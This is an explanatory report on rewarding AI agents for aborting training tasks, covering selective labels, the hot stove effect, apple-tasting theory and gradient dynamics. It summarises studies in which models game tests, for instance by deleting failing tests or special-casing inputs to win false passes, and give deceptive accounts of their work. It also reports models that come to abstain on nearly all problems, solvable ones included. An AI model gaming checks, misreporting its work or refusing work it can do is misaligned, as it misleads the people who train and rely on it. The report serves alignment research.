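# Selective labels and lost feedback when agents abort training tasks

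## What an aborted task leaves unknown

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and reward. Here the system is an agent, a language model that edits files, runs commands or uses other tools. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and an update to the model makes the behavior that led to good scores more likely. A trainer may also let the agent abort, which means ending the task without submitting anything for checking and collecting a small reward. Aborting saves computing time and gives the agent an alternative to cheating when a task has no honest solution, but the trainer doesn't learn whether the agent would have passed or failed. Because the agent chooses which tasks to abort, it also determines which tasks provide evidence of what it can do. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and they have also found it in criminal justice, insurance and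 health care.

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for training agents on software work. Each task includes a problem statement, a copy of a code repository and a verifier, which runs tests on whatever the repository contains when the agent stops. A single run may take many calls to the model, with file reading, editing and test runs in between, but the verifier returns a result only at the end, either 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.

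The update then compares runs with one another. In group-based training, whose best-known form is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times. Each run's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight runs pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing run gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing run −0.58. Training shifts the model toward the choices made in the two passing runs. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero. Du and colleagues note that such a group contributes no gradient, which means it does not change the model.

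Suppose an abort earns a reward of 0.3. If one of eight runs on a hard task passes, five fail and the agent aborts two, the average reward is 0.2. The advantages are +2.44 for the pass, +0.31 for each abort and −0.61 for each failure. Training therefore encourages aborting on this task, though less than it encourages passing, and discourages failed attempts. This is consistent with the rewards, because only one of the six attempts passed, for an average reward of about 0.17, which is less than an abort earns. If the agent aborts all eight runs, every reward is 0.3, every advantage is zero, and no outcome is checked.

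### Why a trainer would pay an agent to stop

Collections of training tasks contain broken ones, such as a task whose test contradicts the instructions or a repair that needs a file nobody supplied. On such a task, an honest attempt earns 0 however good the work is. The agent can still earn 1 by deleting the failing test, or by writing code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected output. Researchers call this reward hacking. It produces a false pass, which is a run that passes the check without a legitimate solution. An update based only on the verdict reinforces a false pass exactly as it reinforces a real one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly explains that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

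Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured what models do when cheating is the only way to pass. They altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, for example by requiring two different answers from the same function call. They told the models to put the specification first, so any pass was a false pass. On one set of these tasks, built from real software repositories, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% and its o3 model 49%. The researchers then let the models submit a short string that flagged the task for a human and ended the run. False passes fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, though the option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original, solvable benchmark also dropped slightly, presumably in part because models flagged tasks they could have finished.

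Some newer models cheat even when they have an exit. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. An agent could report the fault, submit correct code that failed the test, or cheat, which the instructions forbade. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated; these agents were in teams but had not yet seen a teammate's work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 of its cases, even when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Both studies tested finished models without training them. They show that models respond to an exit and to a promise of acceptance, but not how rewarding aborts would affect models over thousands of training updates.

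OpenAI used such a reward when training GPT-5. It set up tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible, with a missing network connection, a disabled browsing tool or an absent image, and rewarded the model for honestly admitting that it could not finish. In tests on coding tasks with obstacles, OpenAI classified 17% of GPT-5's responses as deceptive, compared with 47% of o3's. With broken browsing tools, the figures were 11% for GPT-5 and 61% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the reward contributed. OpenAI had also created the obstacles itself, so it knew which tasks warranted a reward for admitting failure. Most trainers who offer a general abort option don't know this, and a flat reward for aborting goes to every abort, including those on tasks that nobody has inspected.

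### The price of aborting

Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let *a* be the abort reward, and let *p* be the success rate, the chance that the current model passes the check if it attempts the task. The average reward for an attempt is then *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so an agent that maximizes expected reward attempts the task when *p* is greater than *a* and aborts when *p* is less than *a*. If *a* = 0.2, the agent aborts every task it expects to pass less than 20% of the time.

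Work on question answering, where the equivalent of aborting is abstaining ("I don't know"), usually defines the payoffs differently. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives the common form: a positive reward for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. If these are +1, 0 and −λ, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − λ(1 − p), which is positive exactly when p > λ/(1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call λ/(1 + λ) Chow's threshold, after the author of two founding papers on abstention from 1957 and 1970.

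Giving 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer is equivalent to giving a reward of a = λ/(1 + λ) for aborting and 0 for a wrong answer. Adding λ to each of the rewards +1, 0 and −λ gives 1 + λ, λ and 0, and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1, λ/(1 + λ) and 0. Neither step changes which choice has the higher expected reward. Conversely, an abort reward of a corresponds to a penalty of λ = a/(1 − a). TruthRL sets λ = 1, which is equivalent to an abort reward of 0.5. A penalty of 4 corresponds to an abort reward of 0.8, and an abort reward of 0.1 to a penalty of one ninth. In group-based training, both schemes produce the same advantages, because subtracting the group's average removes the added constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier.

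So far p has been a single number that the agent weighs once, but it can change during a long run. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats abstention as an action available at every step of a model's reasoning, and its rule stops the run when the expected reward of continuing falls below the abort reward. Being able to stop later changes the decision at the start. Suppose a = 0.2 and a task appears to have a 15% chance of passing, but a first look at the code will show, with equal probability, either a workable approach with a 30% chance of passing or a dead end. Committing to the task in advance has an expected reward of 0.15, which is less than the reward for aborting. Looking first and aborting only at the dead end has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25, which is more. An agent that aborts at once because p is below a can therefore abort too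 early even by its own rewards.

In Davidov and colleagues' account, the abort reward a is the value of a fallback, such as a human expert or a more capable model that takes over. A training run often has no fallback, so somebody has to choose a. On a broken task, p is the chance of a false pass, so aborting beats cheating only if a exceeds p. If cheats get past the checker half the time, a has to be above 0.5. But then the same agent should also abort every sound task that it solves less than half the time, including hard ones on which it might still improve. This comparison covers only payoffs. A trainer can also lower the value of cheating with better checks or penalties for detected cheats, and the models in *ImpossibleBench* used their exit without any stated reward for it.

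Trainers could avoid this dilemma by rewarding only aborts that come with proof. A related proposal, published in early 2026 and untested when it appeared, would let a model report a training task as hackable and would give an accepted report a higher reward than a pass, say 1.1. The model must explain the flaw and supply two short submissions that differ by only a few lines and both plainly deserve to fail. If one of them passes, the flaw is real. A panel of other models judges the report, and a human confirms any that the panel accepts. An occasional rejected report brings neither reward nor penalty, and the model receives the same task again without the option to report. Habitual false reports are penalized. Trainers would also include some tasks they believe are secure and some with a known flaw, to catch models that report too much or exploit the flaws they find.

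A flat abort reward could never be as high as 1.1, because at any value of 1 or above an agent would do best to abort every task. The proposal can exceed that limit because false reports should go unrewarded. But it requires a lot of machinery, including judges that a model might learn to fool. It also covers only faults in the task, such as a test that accepts wrong answers, which a third party can check on the spot. A model that reports a task as too hard for it is making a claim about p, and the direct way to check that claim is to have the model attempt the task.

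### Unsolvable, out of reach, or only thought to be

An abort can have three explanations, which discussions of abstention often conflate. The task may be unsolvable, with no legitimate solution. It may be solvable but too hard for the current model, whose success rate on it is close to zero, although a stronger model, or the same model after more training, would solve it. Or the model may merely predict that it will fail, rightly or wrongly. A trainer would repair or discard the task in the first case, keep it for later in the second, and get the model to attempt it in the third if the prediction is wrong.

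It is easiest to be certain that a task was impossible when someone made it impossible on purpose. For example, a function call cannot return two different answers at once, so a test that demands both is logically impossible to pass. Even so, Zhong and colleagues, who had a language model write such contradictory tests, checked the repository tasks by running them against the original solution and an empty change. They discarded 3.4% of the contradictory versions and 8.8% of those in which the model had altered a single expected value, because something passed that should have failed. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) instead collects successful runs from various agents on a task, finds the tools that every one of those runs used, and removes them. This is strong evidence that the task is infeasible, but slightly weaker than a contradiction, because it depends on which solutions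 those agents happened to find.

Solvability can also depend on the state of the machine. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable repair tasks and injected faults into the environment around them. Some faults, such as a source folder that the agent may not write to, last until a person restores access. Others, such as a command that fails once, clear on a retry. An agent that gives up at the first error is right to stop for the first kind and wrong to stop for the second. The study defines over-persistence as carrying on after seeing enough to know that outside help is needed, and premature handoff as stopping before a reasonable attempt at recovery. Over-persistence was common. Among runs that needed outside help, 98.6% gathered sufficient evidence of it, yet 34.0% used all 80 steps they were allowed. A tool for escalating to a human cut that share to 6.7%,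 but it also introduced a few premature handoffs on tasks that would have recovered. The researchers could count those handoffs only because they had planted the faults and knew which would clear, information that an ordinary training log does not contain.

A success on an ordinary task shows that the task is solvable, unless it is a false pass. A failure is only weak evidence that the task is unsolvable. Suppose that 80% of a collection's tasks are solvable, and that the current model passes a given solvable task one time in five. After one failed attempt, the probability that a task is solvable drops from 80% to 76%. After eight failures in a row, it is still about 40%. If the model passes solvable tasks only one time in fifty, eight failures lower the probability only to 77%.

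An abort contains no attempt, so it is evidence that a task is unsolvable only to the extent that the agent aborts unsolvable tasks more often than solvable ones. To measure that difference, the trainer needs another source of information about which aborted tasks were solvable. Without it, the trainer can't safely assume either that they were solvable or that they weren't. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model trained under a heavy penalty abstained on at least 99% of new problems, including every one that it had solved in all eight samples before training.

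### Outcomes that depend on the decision

The term "selective labels" for this gap comes from research on human decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) defines it with the example of bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, based partly on whether the defendant would fail to return for the hearing. The court can observe that outcome only if the judge releases the defendant. The recorded outcomes therefore come from people whom judges considered safe enough to release. These people are not a random sample of defendants, so anyone who tests a prediction rule on their records is using the wrong population. Judges may also act on information that isn't in the file, so two defendants who look identical on paper can differ in ways that affected both the decision and the outcome.

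Most of this also applies to an agent, whose attempts correspond to the judge's decisions to release and whose aborts correspond to decisions to jail. Like the judge, the agent may respond to features that have not been recorded, in this case features of a task that the trainer did not record. Verdicts can also be missing because a run crashed, and Du and colleagues exclude runs that fail for such reasons from the update. Crashes can affect any run, whereas aborts are meant for tasks where the agent expects to do badly. The records that show how good the agent is also supply the updates that shape its next decisions, which does not happen in a study of past bail decisions.

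Aborting a task resembles deferring it to an expert, except that deferral returns an answer the trainer can learn from. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) studies the extreme case, in which the learner receives feedback only when it abstains, because abstaining triggers the expensive process that yields a reliable label. That learner gets feedback mostly on the cases it finds hard and none on its confident mistakes, whereas an aborting agent gets no feedback on the cases it finds hard.

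*Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) sets up the problem as the aborting agent faces it. The learner sees cases one at a time and either predicts, with a loss of 1 if wrong, or abstains, with a fixed loss c. (In the notation above, a = 1 − c.) It learns the true label only if it predicts. The paper contrasts this with the older setting that goes back to Chow, in which the learner works from a fixed set of examples and knows every label, so it gives up no information by abstaining. In the online setting, the true label shows how every rival rule would have done on that case, including rules that would have abstained, since their loss is always c. Without the label, the learner can score only the rules that would have abstained.

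An agent on a coding task learns less from a mistake than this learner does. The learner has only two possible labels, so a wrong prediction reveals the right one. An agent whose repair fails learns that this repair doesn't work, but may still need many attempts before one passes.

An example shows how the gap affects a trainer's estimate. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks. It attempts 700 and passes 560. It aborts the other 300, but would have passed 60 of them.

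| | Attempted | Aborted | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Passes if attempted | 560 | 60 (never observed) | 620 |
| Success rate | 80% | 20% | 62% |

The agent's measured success rate is 80%, but it would be 62% if the agent attempted every task. The trainer sees only the first column of the table and the number of aborted tasks, 300. From these, the true rate could be anywhere from 56%, if the agent would have failed every aborted task, to 86%, if it would have passed them all. Estimators for the missing outcomes can narrow this range only with further assumptions.

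The 18-point gap can occur even if the agent made no mistake. With an abort reward of 0.3, the agent collects 560 + 300 × 0.3 = 650, more than the 620 it would get by attempting everything. With an abort reward of 0.1, it collects 590, which is 30 less than it would get by attempting everything. The measured success rate is 80% in both cases.

The 20% average for the aborted tasks doesn't show how the agent's chance of passing varied from task to task. The agent may have had a 20% chance on each of the 300, in which case it was right to abort them all for a reward of 0.3. Or it may have been certain to pass 60 and certain to fail the other 240, in which case it gave up 0.7 in reward on each of the 60, or 42 in total. The records would be the same in both cases, with 300 aborts and no pass or fail results. They would also stay the same if practice on the other 700 tasks later raised the agent's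 chance on each aborted task to 50%. Each further abort would then lose 0.2 in expected reward, but as long as the agent kept aborting and nobody forced an attempt, it would get no results that could correct its behavior.

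## Mathematical results on learning only from attempts

An agent that overestimates its chances on some kind of task will attempt it and learn of the mistake from its failures. If it underestimates its chances, it aborts and gets no result that could reveal the mistake. Overestimates therefore tend to disappear while underestimates persist, even if the agent draws the right conclusion from every result it sees.

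A small example shows how often this happens. A learner faces a long series of tasks of one kind. Aborting earns a reward of 0.4 and the true success rate is 0.6, so the learner should attempt every task. But it doesn't know the success rate, so it starts with a Beta(1,1) prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, its mean estimate of the rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). It attempts a task if this estimate is at least 0.4 and aborts otherwise.

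The estimate starts at 0.5, so the learner attempts the first task. If it fails, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the learner aborts the second task. An abort changes neither s nor f, so the estimate stays at 1/3 and the learner aborts every later task. This happens with probability 0.4, the chance that the first attempt fails.

A learner that succeeds at first can still quit later. The estimate falls below 0.4 exactly when 2f − 3s is 2 or more. The value of 2f − 3s follows a random walk that starts at 0, rises by 2 with each failure, falls by 3 with each success, and ends if it reaches 2 or 3. The table lists the first five points at which the walk can end.

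| Successes so far | Failures that make the learner quit | Chance of quitting at this point | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.038 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.028 | 0.466 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.008 | 0.474 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.008 | 0.482 |

Let h(d) be the chance that the learner ever quits when the walk is d below the quitting line. Considering one more attempt gives h(d) = 0.4 h(d − 2) + 0.6 h(d + 3), with h(0) = h(−1) = 1 because the learner has already quit at those points. Substituting h(d) = z^d gives 0.6z⁵ − z² + 0.4 = 0. Each attempt moves the walk 1 away from the line on average (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1), so h must shrink toward zero as d grows, and only the roots with absolute value below 1, 0.716 and −0.596, can contribute. Fitting the two starting conditions gives h(d) = 0.871 × 0.716^d + 0.129 × (−0.596)^d. The learner starts at d = 2, so its total chance of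 quitting is 0.493.

So about 49% of such learners end up permanently aborting a kind of task they would pass 60% of the time, each losing 0.2 in expected reward per task. The rest keep attempting it, and their estimates approach the true pass rate of 0.6.

Suppose instead that the true rate is 0.2, so attempting is the mistake. The average step is then +1, and the learner is certain to quit. Because the walk ends at 2 or 3, quitting takes between two and three attempts on average. Each attempt lowers expected reward by 0.2, so the total loss is between 0.4 and 0.6. A learner that is too pessimistic loses that much in two or three tasks, and its losses continue with each further task.

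A learner with a stronger prior quits wrongly less often. If it starts from a Beta(10,10) distribution, which has the same mean but as much weight as 20 observations, it quits only when 2f − 3s reaches 11. With a true rate of 0.6, it quits only about 2% of the time. But with a true rate of 0.2, it takes 11 or 12 attempts on average to quit and loses more than 2 in reward before it does.

### The hot stove effect

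Organization theorists and psychologists call this pattern the hot stove effect. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the name to Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a stove, hot or cold. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that repeating whatever has worked is enough to make people and organizations avoid risky and new options, which is usually explained by a dislike of risk or change. The avoidance arises because an option that looks worse at first than it really is gets dropped. They also found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but keeps the learner longer with options that really are bad, the same tradeoff that the stubborn learner above makes.

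A learner can develop this bias without quitting completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considered a learner that samples less after a bad start. In one example, the payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative, and averages them all. The expected result is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end with a negative average, because later samples dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more samples bring the expected final average down to 1/6, but if they average −1, one more sample brings it only to −2/3. An agent that aborts most but not all tasks of some kind would therefore still tend to underrate itself for a while, though the bias fades as samples accumulate.

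Denrell proved that replacing simple averaging with Bayesian updating, which gives small samples less weight, only partly solves the problem. If the true averages vary from learner to learner as the Bayesian prior assumes, the final beliefs are correct on average. But when the prior and the payoffs are both normally distributed and sample size increases with the early belief, most learners end up below the prior mean. Because learners with a good start collect more data, more of them fall below the mean than learners with a bad start rise above it. For example, the learner that quit after one failure made no error of inference, because 1/3 is the right estimate after one failure from a uniform prior.

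A laboratory game shows the effect in people. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), Fazio, Eiser and Shook had 88 students play "BeanFest", in which beans differ in shape and number of speckles. Eating a bean added or removed 10 units of energy, depending on its type. The students saw 36 beans three times each and decided every time whether to eat. They learned a bean's effect only by eating it, and were paid 5 cents for each unit of energy left at the end. Afterwards they sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones.

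Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment with 208 students to test whether this happened because people remember losses better than gains. Some saw results only for the beans they accepted. The others also saw the effect that each rejected bean would have had. The gap between good and bad beans was large in the first group and absent in the second, which is strong evidence that the missing feedback caused it. Describing the game in terms of gains rather than losses made no difference.

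In a further experiment with 75 students, a note from a supposed earlier player described one type of bean, sometimes falsely. Students who wrongly expected these beans to be good tried them, and by the fourth encounter avoided them as often as students who had been warned correctly. Students who wrongly expected them to be bad mostly kept avoiding them through all 15 encounters. Among students for whom the described beans were good, the number of times a student had tried them correlated closely (0.89) with how accurately the student later classified them.

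Missing feedback explains only part of the pessimism in these experiments. Students tended to classify new beans as bad, and this tendency was just as strong in the group that saw every result. People also have reasons for caution that a trained model may lack, so the experiments are better evidence that missing feedback can cause pessimism than of how large the effect would be in AI agents.

### When giving up is the best policy

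The learner in the worked example compares its estimate with the abort reward and ignores the value of what it would learn from an attempt. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out what a learner should do if it accounts for that value. The setting is the same. Cases of one kind arrive one after another, and the learner accepts or rejects each. The success rate is fixed but unknown, and only accepted cases reveal an outcome. Accepting earns 1 − c after a success and −c after a failure, and rejecting earns 0. If c equals the abort reward a, these are the payoffs of attempting and aborting, each reduced by a.

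In Wei's first version, future rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies the value of each successive case. If the learner has the equivalent of n observations and a mean estimate of p̂, the value of its position is

V(n, p̂) = max{0, p̂ − a + γ[p̂ · V(after a success) + (1 − p̂) · V(after a failure)]}.

The 0 is the value of quitting. The second term is the expected gain or loss on the present case plus the discounted value of what comes next. Wei proved that randomizing doesn't help here. The learner should attempt every task while the second term is positive. Otherwise it should stop permanently, because its estimate can't change after it stops.

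The best threshold starts below a and rises toward it as observations accumulate. An early attempt can change the estimate a lot and so improve many later decisions. After hundreds of results, another attempt changes the estimate little, so the learner should just compare p̂ with a.

The learner in the example looks hasty by this standard. After one failure its estimate is 1/3, so another attempt loses 0.067 on average compared with aborting. But with probability 1/3 the attempt succeeds and raises the estimate to 0.5, which makes each further attempt worth 0.1 more than an abort. With γ = 0.99, a gain of 0.1 on every later task totals 10, so trying once more is worth at least −0.067 + 0.99 × 1/3 × 10, or about 3.2. A similar but longer calculation shows that another attempt is still worthwhile after three straight failures, when the estimate is 0.2. A learner that follows Wei's rule therefore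 can't quit before its fourth failure. The chance that it fails its first four attempts is under 3%, compared with a 40% chance that the hasty learner quits after its first attempt.

Some learners will still quit wrongly under the best rule. They could avoid this only by making more attempts, but the expected loss from those attempts exceeds the discounted benefit.

How soon a learner should quit depends on how often it can use what it learns. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) covers cases that come in a finite number of recognizable kinds. The best policy applies a separate threshold rule to each kind, with its own effective discount factor. A kind that makes up a share q of all cases appears on average once every 1/q cases, and its effective factor is qγ/(1 − (1 − q)γ). For a kind that makes up 1% of cases, with γ = 0.99, this is about 0.50. With that factor, the best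 policy in the worked example would be to quit after a single failure. A learner maximizing total discounted reward therefore has good reason to give up quickly on rare kinds of task.

Wei reached the opposite conclusion for a learner judged by its average reward over an unlimited future. Any finite number of failed attempts has no effect on that average, but wrongly quitting lowers it permanently. The best policies keep a positive chance of accepting, however discouraging the evidence. The theorem doesn't determine how large that chance should be. Wei sketches one policy that would fit, which has a testing phase that grows without limit but takes up a shrinking share of all cases, and then compares p̂ with c.

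Giving up is therefore rational if the remaining tasks are so few or so distant that the benefit of a discovery wouldn't make up for the reward lost in seeking it. The reward for a single training task normally leaves out this future benefit. A learner that maximizes only the reward on the present task behaves like Wei's with γ = 0, and quits as soon as its estimate drops below a. The trainer has a much longer horizon, because they want a capable model at the end. Wei's results also assume a fixed success rate, but practice on other tasks can raise a model's success rate on the tasks it aborts, which gives the trainer another reason to keep some attempts going.

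### The cost of checking rejected cases

Computer scientists have used a model called apple tasting to study how many attempts are enough. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) introduced it in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. Apples arrive one at a time, and the learner looks at each and decides whether to taste it or discard it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Spam filters face the same problem, since users rarely check the mail that a filter has removed. For agents, tasting is attempting a task and discarding is aborting it. The model penalizes both mistakes equally, which corresponds to an abort reward of 0.5.

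In a fuller paper from 2000, Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert a learner designed for complete feedback into one that works under this restriction. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the result. If the original learner, given complete feedback, would taste at most M₊ rotten apples and reject at most M₋ good ones, then the converted learner makes at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) mistakes on average over T apples.

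Randomly tasting some of the apples the original learner would discard is enough to reach this bound. The new learner tastes every apple the original would taste, and tastes each of the others with a small probability q. Most of these extra apples may be rotten, which adds at most qT mistakes. The extra tasting also lets the learner eventually discover each of its wrong beliefs about good apples. Each discovery takes 1/q chances on average, so the learner discards at most M₋/q good apples in all. The sum qT + M₋/q is smallest at q = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T·M₋).

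With 10,000 apples, M₊ = 10 and M₋ = 4, a learner with complete feedback makes at most 14 mistakes. With apple-tasting feedback, it should taste 2% of the apples it would otherwise reject (q = 2%), and it makes at most 410 mistakes on average. With a million apples, the best q falls to 0.2% and the bound rises to 4,010. The bound grows about tenfold for a hundred times as many apples, so the bound on mistakes per apple falls from about 4% to 0.4%.

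Raman and colleagues asked which problems force a learner to make these extra mistakes. They first assume that some rule from a known collection correctly labels every apple. With complete feedback, the number of mistakes then either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to T. Apple tasting adds a third possibility, growth in proportion to √T. Which case applies can depend on whether good or bad apples are the exception. If every variety is good except one, the learner can taste everything and will make only one mistake, because the first rotten apple identifies the bad variety. If every variety is rotten except one, a learner with complete feedback can also make just one mistake, by rejecting everything until it learns that it rejected a good apple. An apple taster can't use this strategy because it gets no feedback on the apples it rejects.

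An example with a million apples, 1,000 of each of 1,000 varieties, shows where the square root comes from. A learner that tastes one apple of every variety makes about 1,000 mistakes, and if one variety is good, a learner that tastes none also makes 1,000, because it passes up every apple of that variety. Both figures are the square root of a million. If the number of varieties were fixed, the learner would only have to taste each one once, so the difficulty arises when new varieties keep appearing.

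An agent's results are noisy, since it may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so no rule will label every task correctly. Raman and colleagues cover this case by counting how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best rule in the collection. For the best possible learner, the expected excess over T tasks lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T). Here L is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an opponent could force on the best deterministic learner with complete feedback and no noise. If L is finite, the excess per task still shrinks toward zero as T grows.

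Until recently it was unclear whether the learner had to randomize. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gave the first broadly applicable method without randomness. When a rule from the collection labels every apple correctly, the method makes at most on the order of √(LT log T) mistakes. In this noise-free setting, a deterministic learner can learn any collection that a randomized one can. A fixed schedule of checks can therefore replace random checks there, with somewhat more mistakes in the worst case.

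These results assume that an opponent picks the order of the apples. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner sees the whole batch and picks the order itself, as a company does when it decides which applicants to interview next. This can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose an apple is good if it is larger than some unknown size. The learner can start with the largest apple and work down, making only one mistake, at the first rotten apple, whereas an opponent who picks the order can force mistakes in proportion to the number of apples. Tasks sorted from easy to hard would have the same structure if success depended only on difficulty.

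Devale and colleagues proved that when some rule fits all the labels, the number of mistakes on n apples has exactly four possible growth rates. It can stay constant, grow without limit but no faster than log n, grow roughly as √n, or grow in proportion to n. If there is a single good variety among many bad ones, choosing the order doesn't help much, and the rate is still about √n. Looking at the apples gives no hint of where to start, so the learner has to taste its way through them. With noisy labels, only the rates of roughly √n and n remain.

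### Comparing rules when some losses are missing

A learner may also have to find the best of several rules for when to attempt. Cortes and colleagues studied this problem for predictors that can abstain for a fixed loss c. Their candidates, called experts, each combine a way of predicting with a rule for when to abstain. They use a feedback graph, in which an arrow from expert i to expert j means that using i reveals the loss j would have had. On any given input, an expert that predicts has arrows to all the others, while one that abstains has arrows only to those that would also abstain.

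The obvious estimate of an expert's loss, its average over the rounds in which the loss was visible, can be badly wrong because those rounds aren't a fair sample. Cortes and colleagues illustrate the problem with two experts. To put numbers to their example, suppose half of all inputs are of kind A, half are of kind B, and abstaining incurs a loss of 0.3. The cautious expert is wrong on 20% of A inputs and abstains on every B input, so its true average loss is 0.25. The bold expert always predicts. It is wrong on 40% of A inputs and never wrong on B inputs, so its true average loss is 0.20 and the learner should prefer it.

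Suppose the learner has judged both experts on a few hundred inputs of kind A. The cautious expert looks better, with a loss of 0.20 against 0.40, so the learner adopts it. When B inputs arrive, the cautious expert abstains and the label stays hidden. The learner's estimate for the bold expert stays at 0.40 because the learner never sees labels for the inputs on which that expert excels. The cautious expert's average loss rises to 0.25, which is still below 0.40, so the learner keeps following it and loses 0.05 more per round than it would with the bold expert.

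Algorithms of this type usually guard against premature conclusions with a bonus for uncertainty. They subtract the bonus from each expert's average loss, and then use the expert with the lowest result. The bonus is larger for experts whose loss they have observed less often. This doesn't solve the problem here, because every A input reveals the bold expert's loss again, so the bonus shrinks even though the average describes only half of the inputs. Cortes and colleagues proved that in some problems this method is almost certain to do worse than the best expert by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

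One safe solution is to share information between experts only when it can never be selective. If expert j abstains on every input on which expert i abstains, then using i always reveals j's loss, so the estimate of j's average loss is unbiased. Few pairs of experts meet this condition, so most observations go unused.

Their algorithm UCB-GT relaxes the condition. It estimates from past inputs how often i abstains while j would predict, and uses i's rounds to update its estimate of j's loss if this frequency is below a limit that tightens over time. In the few rounds where j's loss is needed but missing, the algorithm records a loss of zero, as if j had been right. This makes j look slightly too good, which is safer than making it look too bad, because the algorithm is then more likely to use j and observe its actual loss. In the example, the cautious expert abstains on half of all inputs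 while the bold one predicts, so UCB-GT doesn't use the cautious expert's rounds to update its estimate for the bold expert. The bold expert's count stays low and its bonus grows until the algorithm uses it and observes its loss on B inputs.

Cortes and colleagues tested UCB-GT on ten datasets, with 2,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and abstention costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. On every dataset, it beat both the strictly safe version and a standard method with no sharing. On most, it performed almost as well as an idealized learner that sees the true label even when it abstains. The proof that UCB-GT works assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. For inputs that an opponent may choose, Cortes and colleagues offer a different algorithm, which picks experts at random and gives more weight to losses that it had little chance of observing.

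UCB-GT can find the bold expert because it has a list of fixed candidates and can check which of them would have predicted on any input. A language model in training has no such list, since it is a single policy that changes with each update. If it never attempts a certain kind of task, there is no other candidate whose growing bonus would lead to an attempt.

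## How gradient training can silence tasks a model can solve

An apple taster needs outcomes to correct its beliefs about apples. Language models usually learn through policy gradient methods such as GRPO, which don't require any belief about success rates. The update uses only the rewards of runs sampled from the current model. An abort earns a known reward, so the update can be computed without knowing whether the model would have solved the task.

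The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose the model attempts a task with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Here v, called the logit, is a number that the model computes from the task and that training can raise or lower. It is 0 at an attempt probability of 50% and about −4.6 at 1%. The expected reward is

a + σ(v)(p − a),

and its slope with respect to v is σ'(v)(p − a), where σ'(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). A policy gradient estimates this slope from sampled runs. It multiplies each run's reward by the slope of the log-probability of the chosen action, which is 1 − σ for an attempt and −σ for an abort. The average over both actions is σ · p · (1 − σ) − (1 − σ) · a · σ = σ(1 − σ)(p − a), exactly the slope of the expected reward. The estimate never uses the outcome of a run that didn't happen, and on average it points toward attempting whenever p exceeds a.

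So the objection is right about the direction of the update, but the update becomes too small as the attempt probability falls, because σ'(v) shrinks with it. The table shows this for a task the agent should clearly attempt, with a success rate of 0.9 and an abort reward of 0.2. The last column gives the approximate number of updates needed to bring the attempt probability back to 50% if each followed the exact slope with a step size of 1.

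| Attempt probability | Slope, relative to its value at 50% | Chance that all eight runs in a group abort | Updates to return to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 5% | 19% | 66% | 35 |
| 1% | 4% | 92% | 155 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1,450 |

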